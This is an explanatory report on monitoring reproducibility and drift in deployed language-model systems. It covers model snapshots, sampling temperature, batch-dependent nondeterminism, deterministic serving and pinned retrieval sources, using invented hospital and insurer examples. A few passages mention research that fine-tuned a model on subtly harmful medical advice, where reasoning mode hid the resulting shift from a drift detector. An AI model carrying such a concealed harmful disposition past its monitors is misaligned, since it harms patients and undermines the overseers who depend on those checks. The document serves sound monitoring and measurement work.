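# Monitoring reproducibility and drift in deployed AI systems: frozen models and continuously updated ones

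## What can change in a deployed AI system, and what does it mean to freeze one?

A deployed AI system is one that people use for real work, such as a chatbot on a bank's website or a program that drafts radiology reports. Many recent ones are built around a large language model, a program that learned from a very large body of text to produce text of its own and can therefore answer questions and follow written instructions. Organisations test these systems before release, and monitoring is the measurement that continues afterwards. Much of it checks whether the system gives the same answer when asked again and whether it still works as it did when it passed its tests.

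Both depend on how much of the system its owner keeps still. Two invented systems make the difference concrete.

A hospital runs an assistant that answers drug questions for its nurses and doctors. When a nurse asks for the highest daily dose of paracetamol for an adult with liver disease, software finds the relevant passages in the hospital's guidelines, and a language model writes an answer from them. The hospital approved the assistant after long testing and wants it to stay as it was when approved, so it rents the model from a provider under a dated version name and lets the software search only one edition of the guidelines.

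An insurer handles household claims with an agent, a model that takes a series of steps and operates other software. For a burst pipe, the agent reads the policy and the customer's photographs, looks up repair prices, and then pays, refuses, asks for more documents or hands the case to a human adjuster. The insurer moves the agent to a newer model whenever one performs better. Staff rewrite the agent's instructions as new kinds of fraud appear, and the agent keeps notes on past claims.

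### The parts that can change

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a frozen model is one whose weights no longer change. Customers who rent a model see only its name, however. That name may refer to a snapshot, which is a dated version, or it may be an alias, which the provider can point to a new snapshot. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, lists updates under an unchanged name as one of the ordinary ways a released model changes. He cites Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through one alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Snapshots are also temporary. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire model versions within twelve to eighteen months of general release.

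The software and hardware that run the weights can change while the weights stay the same. A provider may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, or it may make a mistake. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three bugs that affected its Claude Sonnet 4 model in 2025. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, and another fault put stray characters into the output. The interface that customers' software used had not changed.

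Sampling settings control how the software picks each next fragment of text from the probabilities the model assigns. The best known is temperature. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable fragment, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often. Many models also have a reasoning setting, which controls how much working the model writes out before its answer. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, further on medical advice, part of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave answers that shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. Kaplan caused this damage on purpose, so the experiment is little evidence of how often it happens in practice. But a hospital that turns reasoning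 down to cut its bill has clearly changed its system, even if the version name stays the same.

The system prompt is the instructions sent to the model with every request. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and runs its steps. A system can use several prompts to answer one question. *AI Assurance* lists prompts for checking safety, classifying what the user wants, rewriting the query, drafting the answer and formatting it, and notes that a newer model may interpret any of them differently.

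In one small test, the model version affected results more than the instructions did. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) varied the two separately while models rated scientific papers for acceptance, a task rather distant from the subject of this report. When the instructions said that about 30% of submissions get in, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 accepted 12% of the papers and the older Opus 4.6 accepted 92%. Replacing the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with a single line lowered Opus 4.6's acceptance rate to 57% and changed none of Opus 5.5's 24 ratings. Across these changes, no model's acceptance rate moved by more than 25 points, which is not negligible, but the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

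The documents that the system searches can also change. Pinned sources are a recorded version of these documents that stays fixed. Without pinning, if someone in the pharmacy uploads a revised dosing table, the assistant can give a different number the next morning even though no programmer has changed the system. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026), in *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical laboratories, treat version control of the searched documents as essential for this reason.

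The claims agent also has tools and a memory, which the hospital's assistant mostly lacks. Its tools, such as the repair-price database, change whenever their owners update them. Its memory grows with every claim, so it handles its thousandth burst-pipe claim with notes it didn't have for the first.

Freezing an AI system does not stop its users or the outside world from changing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports expert views collected at workshops for the US standards institute NIST. One participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning changes in users' behaviour that result from using the system. For example, a doctor who has learned which phrasings get a short answer asks questions differently from a doctor using the system for the first time.

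| Part | Hospital assistant | Claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed: one snapshot | Change with each new model |
| Serving software and hardware | Fixed only by the provider's promise | In the provider's hands |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Fixed | Staff adjust them |
| System prompt | Fixed | Staff edit it often |
| Harness | Fixed | Changes with new releases |
| Searched documents | Pinned: one edition | Live policy files |
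| Tools | Document search only, fixed | Several, with changing data |
| Memory | None | Grows with every claim |
| Users and the outside world | Change | Change |

In a locked system, the owner keeps the weights, instructions, settings, software and sources all fixed. A continuously updated system is designed so that at least one of those parts changes during use. The hospital wants a locked system, and has one as long as its provider keeps its commitments.

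### Consistency, reproducibility and drift

Consistency is how often repeated runs of the same request give the same answer or the same actions. For the hospital, the answer is nearly all that matters. For agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate the outcome, the path of actions that led to it, and the resources used. Two runs of the claims agent might both pay for the burst pipe, but an auditor would care if only one of them checked the customer's earlier claims first.

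A result is reproducible if someone can obtain it again from the recorded versions and settings. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility in science as obtaining consistent computational results from the same input data, steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis.

Whether a system changes and whether its outputs can be reproduced are separate questions. The claims agent may change every week and still be reproducible, if the insurer keeps every old version working and saves the agent's memory as it stood on the day in question. The hospital's assistant may have complete records and still give one dose in nine runs out of ten and a different dose in the other. In that case, rerunning the assistant can at most reproduce the spread of answers, and the first rerun may not return the answer that a nurse saw in March.

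Drift is a change over time in inputs, behaviour or accuracy that exceeds run-to-run variation, the differences between repeated runs when nobody has changed anything. The term conveys very little unless the writer specifies which of the three has changed.

Drift in inputs, or data drift, would occur if the hospital opened a children's ward and questions about children's doses went from rare to common. The assistant would not have changed, but its tests covered mostly adults. Drift in behaviour would occur if the claims agent handed 12% of claims to human adjusters after an update, up from 5%, and that change could be an improvement.

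Accuracy can drift with no other visible change. If a drug regulator lowers a maximum dose in June, the assistant will keep giving the old figure from its pinned guidelines. Its answers to the same questions stay the same, but they are now wrong. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls this concept drift, the standard machine-learning term for a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. A locked system can therefore be perfectly consistent and reproducible while its accuracy falls, and pinning its sources exposes it to this.

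Of the three, behaviour is the easiest to put a number on. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for two successive versions of a system, *t* and *t*+1:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here *x* is a request drawn from a population of requests 𝒟, and *g* is the type of outcome a version produces for it, such as answering or escalating. *D* is the probability that the two versions produce different types of outcome. The owner estimates it on a reference set, a fixed list of test requests. If the insurer runs 400 old claims through both versions and 36 get a different type of outcome, the estimate of *D* is 36/400, or 9%. Staff can then read those 36 claims. *D* does not measure whether the update was bad, and it misses changes within a type of outcome. If the old version pays £900 on a claim and the new one pays £1,400, both outcomes are "pay",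 so *D* does not count the difference.

The 9% also needs a baseline. Kaplan proposes a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. If the insurer runs the old version twice and 28 of the 400 claims end differently, the noise level is 7% and the update accounts for very little of the 9%. Conclusions drawn without this test are shaky. Chishti and colleagues saw a database function from Sonnet 4 pass all its tests one day and fail one the next, and took this as a sign of a silent change in the provider's infrastructure. They may be right, but they also found that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another, so ordinary variation explains the failure about as well.

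Researchers use the word "drift" inconsistently, and Rao and colleagues describe common terminology as "nascent". For instance, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses "drift" for run-to-run variation, meaning differences among twenty or thirty runs on two unchanged models.

### Between locked and continuously updated

Medical regulators faced this problem before language models were common. *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, defines a "locked" algorithm as one that provides the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. It describes a spectrum from locked algorithms to continuously learning ones. The definition combines two properties that do not always occur together in language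 models. The hospital's assistant does not change with use, yet it may answer the same question differently on Monday and on Tuesday.

The category at the other end of the spectrum, the continually learning model, is also an awkward fit. In the FDA's glossary, such a model has a defined process for changing its behaviour as new data arrive. If the insurer stops upgrading and stays on one snapshot, the weights no longer change and its model is as frozen as the hospital's. But staff still edit the instructions, the price database still updates and the memory still grows, so the agent may treat a burst pipe in December quite differently from one in March. The system is continuously updated even though the model inside it is frozen, and a monitor that tracked only the model's version name would miss these changes.

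If the hospital replaced the guidelines every quarter and left everything else alone, its system would also fall between frozen and continuously updated, because it would be locked for three months at a time. A list of the parts, with the date each last changed, describes either case much better than the word "frozen" alone.

### The 2023 comparison of two versions of ChatGPT

In the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was getting worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. They sent each snapshot the same requests at a temperature of 0.1 with the default system prompt.

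When prompted to reason step by step about whether a number was prime, GPT-4 was right 84.0% of the time in March and 51.1% in June, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about 4. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. On opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between versions. Chen and colleagues also ran each GPT-3.5 version twice, and the two runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers for one version and 7.0% for the other, so the change between versions was well above the noise.

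Press reports followed, including Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quickly raised the main objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They argued that capability, what a model can do, differs from behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Capability comes mostly from the expensive first stage of training. The cheaper fine-tuning that providers repeat afterwards can change behaviour a great deal while leaving capability largely intact.

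The coding result supports them. The June model had wrapped its programs in formatting marks that stopped them from running. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

The prime-number result is less clear. The first version of the paper tested only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that March GPT-4 nearly always said "prime", June GPT-4 nearly always said "composite", and neither could do the task. But the final version of the paper includes 500 composites, and March GPT-4 scores 84% on the full test, too high for a model that always said "prime". The choice of composites probably explains the conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with factors below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, most of which can be identified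 by checking for divisibility by 2, 3 or 5. March GPT-4 could do those checks when told to work step by step. June GPT-4 skipped the steps, and the data don't show whether it had lost the skill or needed a different prompt.

Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that the distinction is little comfort to someone whose product has stopped working. The paper gives the example of an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Its harness expected replies in a set format. The March version of GPT-4 found the right answer to one question but put it in the wrong format, so the harness returned an error. With the harness unchanged, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June.

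OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) had publicly announced the June snapshot, gpt-4-0613, as a new version alongside the March one, gpt-4-0314. A later update to the post acknowledged that performance on some tasks might get worse. Chishti and colleagues (2026) still mistakenly say that the drop in runnable code came "without any version change". Customers who had pinned the March snapshot could keep using it, but OpenAI had scheduled an automatic switch on 27 June for those whose software requested just "gpt-4", so they got a different model under the same name.

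## Why does a frozen model give different answers to the same question?

A pinned snapshot can still give varying answers. When Chen and colleagues ran one GPT-3.5 version twice, they found 7% disagreement between the runs. Some of this variation is deliberate randomness, which customers can sometimes turn off. The rest comes from the way providers run a model for many people at once, which customers have almost no control over.

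### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z* is a token's score and *T* is the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the process.

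Suppose the hospital's assistant has written "The highest daily dose is" and the next token could plausibly be "2", "3" or "4" (grams), with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, so about one nurse in three reads something other than "2". At 0.5, the probability of "2" rises to 87%. At 0.1, "3" or "4" comes up about once in 22,000 draws. The formula is undefined at a temperature of 0, so the software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time.

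Customers can't always choose the temperature. For Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, AWS tells customers of its cloud service in *Claude Fable 5.1* to set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset. If the hospital built its assistant on this model, every answer would involve random draws. Reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, according to a table that users of OpenAI's forum compiled in the thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*.

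Some models can be set to temperature 0, which removes the random draw, but their answers can still vary. Anthropic warned in its 2025 technical reference that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". *Same Prompt, Different Answer* covers 4,104 experiments on eight models, all at temperature 0 with fixed seeds (a seed is the starting number for a computer's random draws). Models that the researchers ran on local machines reproduced their own output 95.6% of the time, compared with 22.1% for models they reached through a provider. In tests that included document search, as the hospital's system does, one model produced no exact matches in 50 runs. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy also varied, by up to 15% between runs, when they ran five hosted models ten times each on eight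 tasks under settings that should have removed all randomness.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store the numbers inside a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. As a result, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total.

A computer that keeps three significant digits can get different totals for 1,230 + 4 + 4 + 4, depending on how it groups the additions. Going from left to right, it computes 1,230 + 4 = 1,234 and rounds to 1,230. The same happens with each remaining 4, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair gives 1,230 and the second gives 8. Their sum is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. The exact sum is 1,242.

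Real models run at precisions not much better than this. A common format, bfloat16, keeps fewer than three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, later published at NeurIPS) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16 the total is either 1.0078 or exactly 1, depending on the order of addition. In the more precise 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

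Errors of this size rarely change which token the model picks, because the most likely token usually leads by a wide margin, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model was choosing between "know" and "have". On one configuration, "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The software always picked the most likely token, so the two outputs diverged at that word.

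Once two answers to the same question diverge, they seldom match again, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 chat requests through a small Llama model one at a time, and again on a server handling six requests a second. The two versions of a reply typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

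### Why other people's requests matter

Rounding makes the order of addition matter, but it doesn't explain why the order would change between two runs of the same request. Many engineers blamed timing. Language models run on GPUs, chips with many processors working in parallel. If the chip adds partial results as each processor finishes, the order depends on which one finishes first.

In September 2025 Horace He rejected this explanation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company where he works. He multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, in bfloat16, and the results were identical to the last bit. The GPU programs that compute a language model's output, known as kernels, use an addition order that doesn't depend on which processor finishes first. (One of the passages He quotes as an example of the timing theory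 comes from Yuan and colleagues. Their measurements don't depend on it.)

The batch does vary. To keep its GPUs busy, a server processes many customers' requests together, and the kernels divide up the work differently depending on how many there are. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a GPU that has two processors and a request that needs the sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, the software splits the sum to keep both processors busy. Each adds one pair, and the GPU then combines the two results. If three other requests arrive at the same moment, there is enough work for both processors without splitting any sums, so each takes whole requests and adds each request's numbers from left to right. With the four numbers above, the request gets 1,240 when processed alone and 1,230 when processed with the others.

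A server given the same batch twice will therefore return the same results. But a customer controls only one request in the batch. The rest come from other users, and their number depends on how busy the service is. He concludes that this variation in batch size is the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying answers at temperature 0. It would also explain the gap in *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, if the local machines in that study handled requests one at a time.

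To measure the effect, He asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per reply. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When he replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same.

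Queens is in New York City, so that particular difference did no harm. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, give a better idea of how often the substance changes. They gave 1,319 school-level maths problems to two models at temperature 0 using SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. They ran the set three times, with 8 problems in progress at once, then 64, then all of them. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, or 2.5%. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 484 and 16.

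If drug questions behaved like maths problems, about one in forty could get a different dose depending on how busy the provider was. That assumption is doubtful, since copying a dose from a guideline is probably a more clear-cut choice than a step in a calculation. The Qwen model's overall accuracy barely changed, from 93.7% to 94.0%, because the answers that went wrong under one load roughly balanced those that came right. A hospital that tracked only average accuracy would not have noticed that individual answers had changed.

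Stored work can also affect the arithmetic, as batch size does. Xin and colleagues point out that servers store the work done on earlier text to avoid repeating it. If the start of a prompt is already stored, the server groups the remaining additions differently than if it had to process the whole prompt.

### Changing the hardware

Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of changing the hardware. They ran four small models, two of them reasoning models, at temperature 0 on all twelve combinations of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests.

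The most quoted result is that the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 varied "by up to 9%" across the configurations on a set of competition maths problems. That figure is a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, so the gap between the best and worst scores was larger. But the set has only 30 problems, so the standard deviation amounts to fewer than three of them. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points, compared with 0.83 and 0.94 for the two ordinary models. Reasoning models look less stable than ordinary ones in this study, but by much less than the 9% figure suggests.

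The texts changed far more than the scores. In bfloat16, more than 90% of the reasoning model's replies on the 500-problem set differed between at least two configurations. The length of its replies to the competition problems had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens, compared with 211 for an ordinary Qwen model. This variation affects costs for anyone who pays by the token.

Running every calculation in 32-bit precision cut the share of differing replies from over 90% to 2.2%, but doubled memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before each calculation. This kept the share of differing replies below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than running fully in 32-bit. Higher precision makes rounding less likely to flip a near-tie, but flips can still happen.

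So if the hospital's provider moved its snapshot from one type of GPU to another, some answers would change under the same version name.

### What repeatable serving costs

He's fixed-order kernels remove the effect of the batch but run more slowly. On a test of 1,000 short replies from an 8-billion-parameter model, the standard software took 26 seconds, his first version took 55, and a version with one improved kernel took 42. The developers of SGLang soon used this work to add a deterministic mode. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 50 trials of the same prompt gave up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and always one in deterministic mode, which also handles temperatures above 0 if the customer supplies a seed. The average slowdown was 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for He's improved version, but the two figures come from different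 workloads and GPUs, so they are not directly comparable.

Nor do they hold for larger models. Xin and colleagues measured the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, the program that He had modified, on models of 30 and 70 billion parameters spread over four GPUs:

| Method | Measured by | Model | Cost against normal serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| He's kernels in vLLM | Thinking Machines Lab | 8 billion parameters, one GPU | 61.5% more time |
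| SGLang's deterministic mode | LMSYS | 8 billion, one GPU | 34.35% more time on average |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Xin and colleagues | 30 and 70 billion, four GPUs | 1.6 to 6.3 times the delay per token |
| vLLM's deterministic mode | Xin and colleagues | 30 and 70 billion, four GPUs | 2.8 to 10.3 times |
| Detent | Xin and colleagues | 30 and 70 billion, four GPUs | 1.01 to 1.22 times |

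The largest slowdowns come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing, but deterministic modes are slow at lighter loads too. These modes can also unfairly slow requests that don't need deterministic answers. Gond and colleagues showed that when one request in a batch of eleven needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and total output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415.

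Most of the work in 2026 has gone into avoiding this slowdown. Gond and colleagues let the server write its reply normally, then recheck short stretches of it under fixed conditions and redo any that don't match. The server runs this check only for requests that need a repeatable answer. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels but process each prompt alone, then pad every batch with dummy entries to the same size. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, also keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes the few settings that let the batch affect which kernel runs.

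Detent's speed depends on how well those settings suit the traffic. With settings tuned for chat, one of the models took more than four times as long on long documents as it did with settings suited to those documents. An operator whose traffic changes will want to retune, and retuning can change the replies. So a customer could get identical answers for a month and slightly different ones the next, even though the weights and version name stayed the same.

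All these guarantees also depend on the setup staying the same. Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only for the same weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and number of GPUs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which opposes deterministic serving on principle, lists driver and library updates among the other things that can alter results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) aims for bit-identical results on different types of GPU by restricting all the arithmetic to a single standardised operation.

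### What commercial services offer

None of the large providers seems to offer this. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a seed setting that makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic". Each reply also includes a system fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI changes its configuration. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* notes that, with the same feature, some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match. We would expect this if He's explanation is right, because a seed fixes the random draws but doesn't affect which other requests are in the batch.

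The personal blog post tianpan.co's *The deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract* (2026) states that no major commercial provider had put batch-invariant kernels into its general service by June 2026. A blog post is weak evidence for a claim about a whole industry, but the providers' own documents are consistent with it. Gond and colleagues also describe deterministic serving as mostly limited to debugging and verification. They attribute this to the cost of building and maintaining special kernels for each model and chip, and note that people who use models for creative work often want variety. There are small exceptions, such as Logital AI, which advertises identical output for the same prompt and seed, though its sales page doesn't prove the claim.

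The hospital could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines with SGLang's deterministic mode switched on. It would give up the strongest commercial models and accept slower replies, but it would control the hardware, software and settings that its provider now controls, and nobody could retire the model. The insurer could use the same set-up to check the model's output on a disputed claim bit for bit, provided it had saved the exact prompt, seed and settings for each step.

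### The same wrong answer every time

In Xin and colleagues' test, SGLang's deterministic mode gave the same text at every load for each of 1,319 maths problems. The Qwen model's accuracy in this mode was 93.63%, about the same as in normal mode, and its 84 wrong answers would be identical on every rerun.

Repeatability can remove a useful warning. If the assistant's scores for "2" and "3" grams are almost tied, a nurse who asks twice on an ordinary server may see both doses and check the guideline. A deterministic server would show the same dose every time, and the nurse would have no sign that the other scored almost as high.

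The guarantee also applies only to identical prompts. Zhao and colleagues define it as the same output for the same prompt and seed, whichever other requests are running. If a nurse types "maximum dose" and a colleague types "highest dose", both would say they asked the same question, but the software receives different inputs, and every calculation from that word on starts from different numbers. If a rounding error in the last digit can tip the choice between two close tokens, a changed word can too.

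## How is consistency measured when the model and its sources are both fixed?

In the hospital's assistant, a nurse types only a small part of the prompt. Search software adds the guideline passages that the model uses to write its answer. If the software picks different passages, the prompt changes, and even a deterministic server can then return a different dose.

### What the hospital has to pin

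Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) describes how it works. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into passages, an embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and a database called the index stores the lists. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a nurse asks about paracetamol and liver disease, the same embedding model converts the question into numbers, and the software sends the language model the question and the few passages whose numbers are closest.

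To keep its sources fixed, the hospital has to save the documents themselves, the rule for splitting them into passages, the version of the embedding model, the index, and the settings that decide how many passages reach the model and in what order. Writing down "2026 edition" doesn't record all of this.

Kim and colleagues changed the technical parts one at a time without changing the facts in the documents. They drew 300 questions from each of five collections, four about company finances and one about invented people and places. They kept only questions that the system, in all ten trials, answered correctly with the documents and incorrectly without them. A failure generally meant that the answer changed even though the documents still contained the evidence for it.

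| Change | Questions that failed, lowest to highest collection |
|---|---|
| Shift every passage boundary by half a passage | 7.3% to 11.0% |
| Cut each passage in two | 5.0% to 14.7% |
| Join neighbouring passages | 2.3% to 8.1% |
| Replace a small embedding model with a larger one | 0% to 13.6% |
| Send three passages to the model instead of one | 2.1% to 9.3% |

In one case, the question was what obstacle a runner called Emily had faced in her marathon training. The system first answered that she had sprained her ankle. After the boundaries moved, it found a different fragment of the same story and answered that she had struggled to fit running around a full-time job.

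These rates are probably higher than a system like the hospital's would have. The test system normally sent the model only one passage, so moving a passage boundary could remove everything relevant. Sending five passages fixed about a third of the failures caused by changes to the documents or index. Kim and colleagues also ran each altered version only once per question, so some of the failures may be ordinary run-to-run variation.

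The index itself is less of a concern. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) built an index five times from the same embeddings and random seeds, and got identical search results every time. When they added about 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920, on average a fifth of the original top 50 results for each query dropped out, and the rest stayed in the same order. The choice of embedding model mattered most. Any two of the three models they compared shared 43% to 54% of their top 50 results.

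Passages with equal scores need a fixed sorting rule so that they always reach the model in the same order. In *LLM Output Drift*, a study of financial tasks, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) sorted passages by score, then by company filing section, and then by identification number. They also logged the version of the document collection for every run.

Recording a source's web address does not replace storing a copy of the source. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tried to archive the official pages behind 87 changes in medical advice. Automatic capture failed for 48 of them, because the sites blocked it or the pages were unavailable.

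### The reference set

When the model and its sources are both fixed, the hospital can ask the same questions again and compare the answers. The reference set might hold 200 drug questions. For each, a pharmacist lists the facts that an acceptable answer must contain, such as "2 grams" and "per day". *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends checking for required facts rather than comparing texts, because a reworded answer can still be right. It also recommends including questions that the assistant should refuse and questions that it has got wrong before.

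Staff rerun the whole list whenever the model version, the prompts, the passage ranking or a large part of the documents changes. None of these should change in a locked system, but the provider's hardware and software can, so the hospital also needs to rerun the list on a regular schedule.

Each run has to start from the same point. *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions* put 79 questions to each chatbot platform five times, opening a new browser session and clearing the stored data each time so that earlier exchanges couldn't influence later ones. *RAG in clinical practice* deliberately varied the number of earlier exchanges. It sent one clinical question 100 times to a system that searched a fixed 2024 cardiology guideline, and repeated this after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 previous questions and answers. If nurses ask the hospital's assistant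 several things in a row, the reference set should include some longer conversations.

*RAGAL* (2026) describes 27 checks used on a technical-support assistant at a government agency. After the team installed a retrained search component, 20 checks passed. After they masked personal data in the documents and rebuilt the index, 23 passed. The team separates checks that should always pass, such as whether the search finds the right document, from checks on generated text, whose results fluctuate. None of the checks that should always pass got worse in either test, so the team attributed the remaining failures to fluctuation. That's reasonable if somebody has rerun the old version often enough to know how much its results fluctuate. Otherwise, the team could mistake a real fault for fluctuation.

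### Comparing the answers

Exact match is the simplest comparison. It counts two answers as the same if their texts are identical, sometimes ignoring capitalization and punctuation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* reports a related measure, the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs. For a small OpenAI model at a temperature of 0.7, the figure was 0.987, so nearly every run produced a new text. Thirty runs that all gave the correct dose in different words would score 1, the worst possible result. The measure also ignores how often each answer appears, so nine answers of "2 grams" and one of "3 grams" score 0.2, the same as five of each.

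Khatchadourian and Franco measured the distance between two texts by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other and dividing by the length of the longer text. By this measure, a 200-character answer that says "3 grams" is only 0.005 away from one that says "2 grams", while a harmless paraphrase may be a hundred times further away. They therefore checked facts separately, recording a difference whenever two answers cited different sources or gave figures more than 5% apart. The 5% threshold reflects what auditors treat as material in company accounts, and it would be too loose for drug doses, where a pharmacist would allow no difference.

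Khatchadourian and Franco's results are most useful for showing how little a short test can establish, since the models are now old and mostly small. They ran each request 16 times per condition. At temperature 0, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave the same text every time, while a 120-billion-parameter model did so in 12.5% of runs. Even with 16 matches out of 16, the 95% confidence interval for the match rate runs from 80.6% to 100%. Khatchadourian and Franco attribute the difference to model size and recommend small models for regulated work. Size is probably not the cause, since Thinking Machines Lab's fixed-order kernels made a 235-billion-parameter model repeatable.

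Pairwise agreement is the chance that two runs give the same answer. If answer *i* appears with probability *pᵢ*, the chance that both runs give it is *pᵢ*², so

$$A = \sum_i p_i^2$$

If an assistant says "2 grams" nine times in ten and "3 grams" otherwise, the chance that two runs agree is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. Staff can estimate this agreement by counting matching pairs of real runs. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and if nine runs say "2 grams", 36 of the pairs match, which gives 80%. Because the measure uses every run, it can distinguish a nine-to-one split from an even one. It doesn't depend on which answer is right, so an assistant that gave the same wrong dose nine times in ten and the right one otherwise would also score 82%.

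Some answers are lists, such as the drugs that interact with warfarin. The Jaccard index divides the number of items that two lists share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists each have five drugs and share four, their Jaccard index is 4/6, or 0.67. The index ignores order and treats a missing trivial interaction the same as a missing fatal one.

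Watter, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating metadata annotation in collaborative research centers*, measured consistency in a workflow in which a language model reads the web pages of public data repositories and records details of biomedical datasets, such as the organism and tissue. They ran six models five times each on the same inputs. The average Jaccard index between runs ranged from 0.784 for the least consistent model to 0.908 for the most consistent. They conclude that a rerun reproduces roughly four-fifths to nine-tenths of the annotations. This slightly understates the consistency, because the index divides the number of shared annotations by the number of distinct annotations in the two runs combined. Two runs with equal numbers of annotations share about 88% of them at an index of 0.784 and about 95% at 0.908.

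The same six models did much worse on correctness than on consistency. Watter and colleagues scored them against earlier expert annotations, using a deliberately strict rule that counted even near-synonyms as errors. The F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrongly added items, ranged from 53.0% to 66.5%. A model can repeat most of its list on every run and still disagree with the experts on a third of it or more.

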